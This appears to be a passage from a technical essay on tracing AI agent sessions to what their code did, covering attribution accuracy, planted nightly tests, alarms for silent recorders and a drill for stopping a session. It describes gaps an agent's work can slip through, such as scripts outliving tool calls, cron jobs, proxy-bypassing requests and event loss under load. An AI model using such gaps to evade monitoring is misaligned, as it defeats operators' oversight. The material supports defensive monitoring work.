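All 126 requests have an owner, so coverage is 100%, but 21 of the links are wrong. Precision, the share of the requests assigned to S17 that came from it, is 56 / 70 = 80%. Recall, the share of S17's requests that the method found, is 56 / 63 = 89%. The 56 correct links are the 43 requests from `bench.py` and 13 of the 20 from `upload.py`.

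Low precision means that an operator who blocks or deletes the work attributed to S17 will also block or delete some of S18's. Low recall means that some of S17's work will continue. If the investigator assigned requests only when exactly one session had work running, the 43 requests from `bench.py` would still be assigned to S17, but the 20 from `upload.py` would stay unknown. Precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 68%. That's a sensible trade before killing or deleting anything, because the operator can still investigate the unknown requests.

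Most studies that measure link accuracy against known answers look at ordinary web services. In *CrossTrace*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that learns the usual delays inside a service and uses them to match incoming requests to outgoing ones. They started with 10,000 non-overlapping requests to a hotel-booking application, so the right matches were known. They then shifted the timestamps to simulate 250 to 1,500 requests at once.

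With 250 to 500 simultaneous requests, the method matched 98% of them correctly. Above 1,000, accuracy was just over 90% for one service and 88% for another. Simply choosing the closest request in time became much less accurate as the load rose.

These figures are probably optimistic for agents. A booking service repeats the same steps thousands of times, so its delays form a pattern that can be learned, but `bench.py` runs only once and provides no such pattern.

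Passing an identifier doesn't depend on such patterns. *Nahida* (2023), which passes the trace context inside the kernel, reports more than 92% accuracy and response times about 2% longer.

Nian and colleagues tested a different kind of link, between a text and the agents that wrote it. Several agents wrote a text together, and each left a statistical signal in its choice of words. An auditor without logs could use the signals to attribute 82–87% of the text's tokens (the word pieces that models produce) to the right agent. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, accuracy fell to 22–24%. The method doesn't cover processes or machines.

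Nobody appears to have published precision and recall for linking tool calls to what an agent's code did. Bao and colleagues haven't measured AgentLoupe's error rates, but they call for tests in which the chain of events is already known.

### Standing tests

Operators therefore have to measure their own systems repeatedly, because a kernel update, a new harness version or a changed proxy rule can open a gap in the records the day after an audit. Published evaluations are little help. Among the provenance systems in their field, Houssel and colleagues found only one whose developers had evaluated whether it loses events, and none that anyone had tested for completeness.

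*ProvMark* (2019) offers a model for regular testing. It runs small programs that each perform a known operation, and compares the graphs that different recorders produce. The programs cover 22 families of system calls. Three recorders produced very different graphs for the same calls, so an operator who replaces one recorder with another should expect the links to change.

For an agent platform, a nightly set of planted scripts could include:

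| Planted item | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ten processes that last 20 milliseconds each | All ten in the record, with the session's cgroup |
| A worker process that forks but never calls exec | In the record, with its parent |
| A child process with an empty environment | Linked through its cgroup |
| A script that outlives its tool call | Linked to the call that started it |
| A job scheduled for two minutes later | Linked through its file, or prevented by a sandbox without a scheduler |
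| A request that ignores the proxy settings | Logged by the proxy, or unable to leave |
| An order for an untagged machine | An error from the provider |
| The same script in two sessions at once | Every item linked to the right session |
| A system job that belongs to no session | No link |

Wong and Chen tested short processes this way on their own recorder, which takes repeated snapshots of the process list. A script started child processes and kept a separate record of each child's process ID and lifetime. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the recorder found 18 of 30 children that lived for about 16 milliseconds. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it found no children that lived that briefly and 13 of 30 that lived for about 263 milliseconds.

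The platform should also count unattributed items, meaning those logged without a session. Many will be harmless. In *Backstitch* (2026), Dang, Wang and colleagues examined 1,088 calls with no visible parent on a large video platform. Of these, 53.3% didn't come from a user's request or had been detached on purpose, and only 15.6% had lost their context. The rest came from configuration problems or helper programs.

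Dang and colleagues find the real breaks by comparing an idle service with the same service under replayed requests. An agent platform can make the same comparison with a sandbox. Suppose the sandbox produces 12 unattributed connections in ten idle minutes and 32 in ten minutes with a planted script. About 20 of the 32 probably come from the script, and their markers will show which ones.

After each repair, Dang and colleagues repeat the test and check that unrelated work hasn't started to inherit the request's context. For that check, the planted set needs a system job that should stay unlinked. Over 112 days of testing and repair, the platform's share of broken calls fell from 20.12% to 8.55%.

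### Alarms for silent recorders

An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that the recorder has stopped. Nian and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their measure of how much of a run the record covers, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

A platform can get a similar signal from a small job that starts one marked process and sends one marked request every minute. If either is missing from the graph two minutes later, the platform raises an alarm. Unlike a signal from the recorder itself, this also tests log delivery and the join.

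Starting a marked process each minute won't reliably show that a recorder is losing a small share of its events. The recorder's own counts of lost events are better for that, and Falco keeps separate counts for some event types, including program starts. A loss of 1–2%, which Falco's guide describes as acceptable on a fleet's busiest servers, is too high for lineage. If each of S17's 10 process starts had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of a complete record would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so about one such session in ten would lack at least one process. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which would affect fewer sessions but leave larger gaps.

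Event loss can be far worse under heavy load. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) stress-tested Sysdig, a kernel recorder, with a script that produced events. Sysdig lost 31–33% of system call events on machines with one processor core and more than 98% on machines with 32. The planted tests should therefore also run while the host is busy.

### A stop drill

Coverage matters most when someone has to stop a session. In a stop drill, the operator starts a planted session in a test account, with a second session beside it that must survive, and then works through four steps:

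1. Revoke the planted session's credentials, including those of any machines it created.
2. Kill its process group, and delete any files through which it scheduled later work.
3. When the provider's log shows that calls with those credentials fail, list the tagged resources, save the list and delete them.
4. Search for every planted marker that is still active.

Revocation comes first because it can take a few minutes and because credentials that still work can be used to undo the later steps. If the operator began by deleting S17's three machines, `bench.py` or a program on one of them could order a fourth. Killing the process group is almost immediate, so the operator should do it right after sending the revocation, without waiting for the revocation to take effect.

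The operator must wait until the calls fail before deleting anything, because any machine created after the list was made would be missing from it. An Auto Scaling group can replace the machines it loses, so the operator should delete the group before its machines. In a real incident, stopping the machines instead of deleting them preserves the disks, which investigators may need.

If the drill stops S17 at 16:12, the process group contains only `upload.py`. Killing the group doesn't affect the line in `/etc/cron.d`, which is neither a process nor a tagged resource. If the operator forgets that file, `rerun.py` will run at 03:00. The search in step 4 therefore has to use the planted markers, because a search by session label would find only items that the earlier steps could already find. It also has to continue past 03:00.

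The operator should record how long the last item kept running, how many items survived, and how many of the other session's items the drill stopped. Both counts should be zero.

### Objections about cost, volume and privacy

Wong and Chen's recorder slowed three test workloads by 409%, 85% and 62%, which suggests that this much recording makes programs too slow. But the recorder takes its snapshots from outside the kernel, and the workloads were very short. The 409% slowdown was an increase from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds.

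Kernel recorders add much less overhead. In Houssel and colleagues' tests, the most efficient one increased processor time by 0.8% for network connections, 1.2% for process starts and 8.1% for file creation. Checking whether each operation succeeded added further overhead. An operator can therefore record processes and connections on every machine, and limit file recording to machines where sessions share files.

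Investigating without good records takes time. Across 20 cases on the video platform, engineers needed a median of 90 minutes to repair one broken link by hand, before review and release.

The volume of data is a stronger objection. In Falco's sample figures, a 96-processor server produced about 93,500 kernel events a second, or roughly 8 billion a day. S17, by comparison, has 76 items. The platform can keep the links for months and the raw events for days, but nobody can recheck a link after its evidence is deleted, so the platform should copy the few fields that support each link into the link's record. Combining repeated events also saves space. In one of Wong and Chen's tests, 50,000 events became a graph of 10,001 nodes that took up 9.5 megabytes.

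Joining the records also makes them more sensitive, because the graph can connect a person's request to every site and file it led to. As with the proxy's log, the platform can leave out the content and keep mainly identifiers, times, program names and destinations. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, for example, logs the name and destination each time a secret is used but never stores the secret's value. To match commands, the platform can store a keyed hash of the arguments, which shows whether two commands are identical without revealing them. It can also keep the table that links sessions to people separately, with stricter access.

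If operators remove too much from the record, they can't answer some questions. Nian and colleagues show that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, no amount of other logging can establish whether the agent followed the rule. Operators should therefore decide which questions they need to answer before choosing what to remove. For example, they may need the text of the prompt to explain why the agent ordered a machine, but they don't need it to trace the machine to its session.
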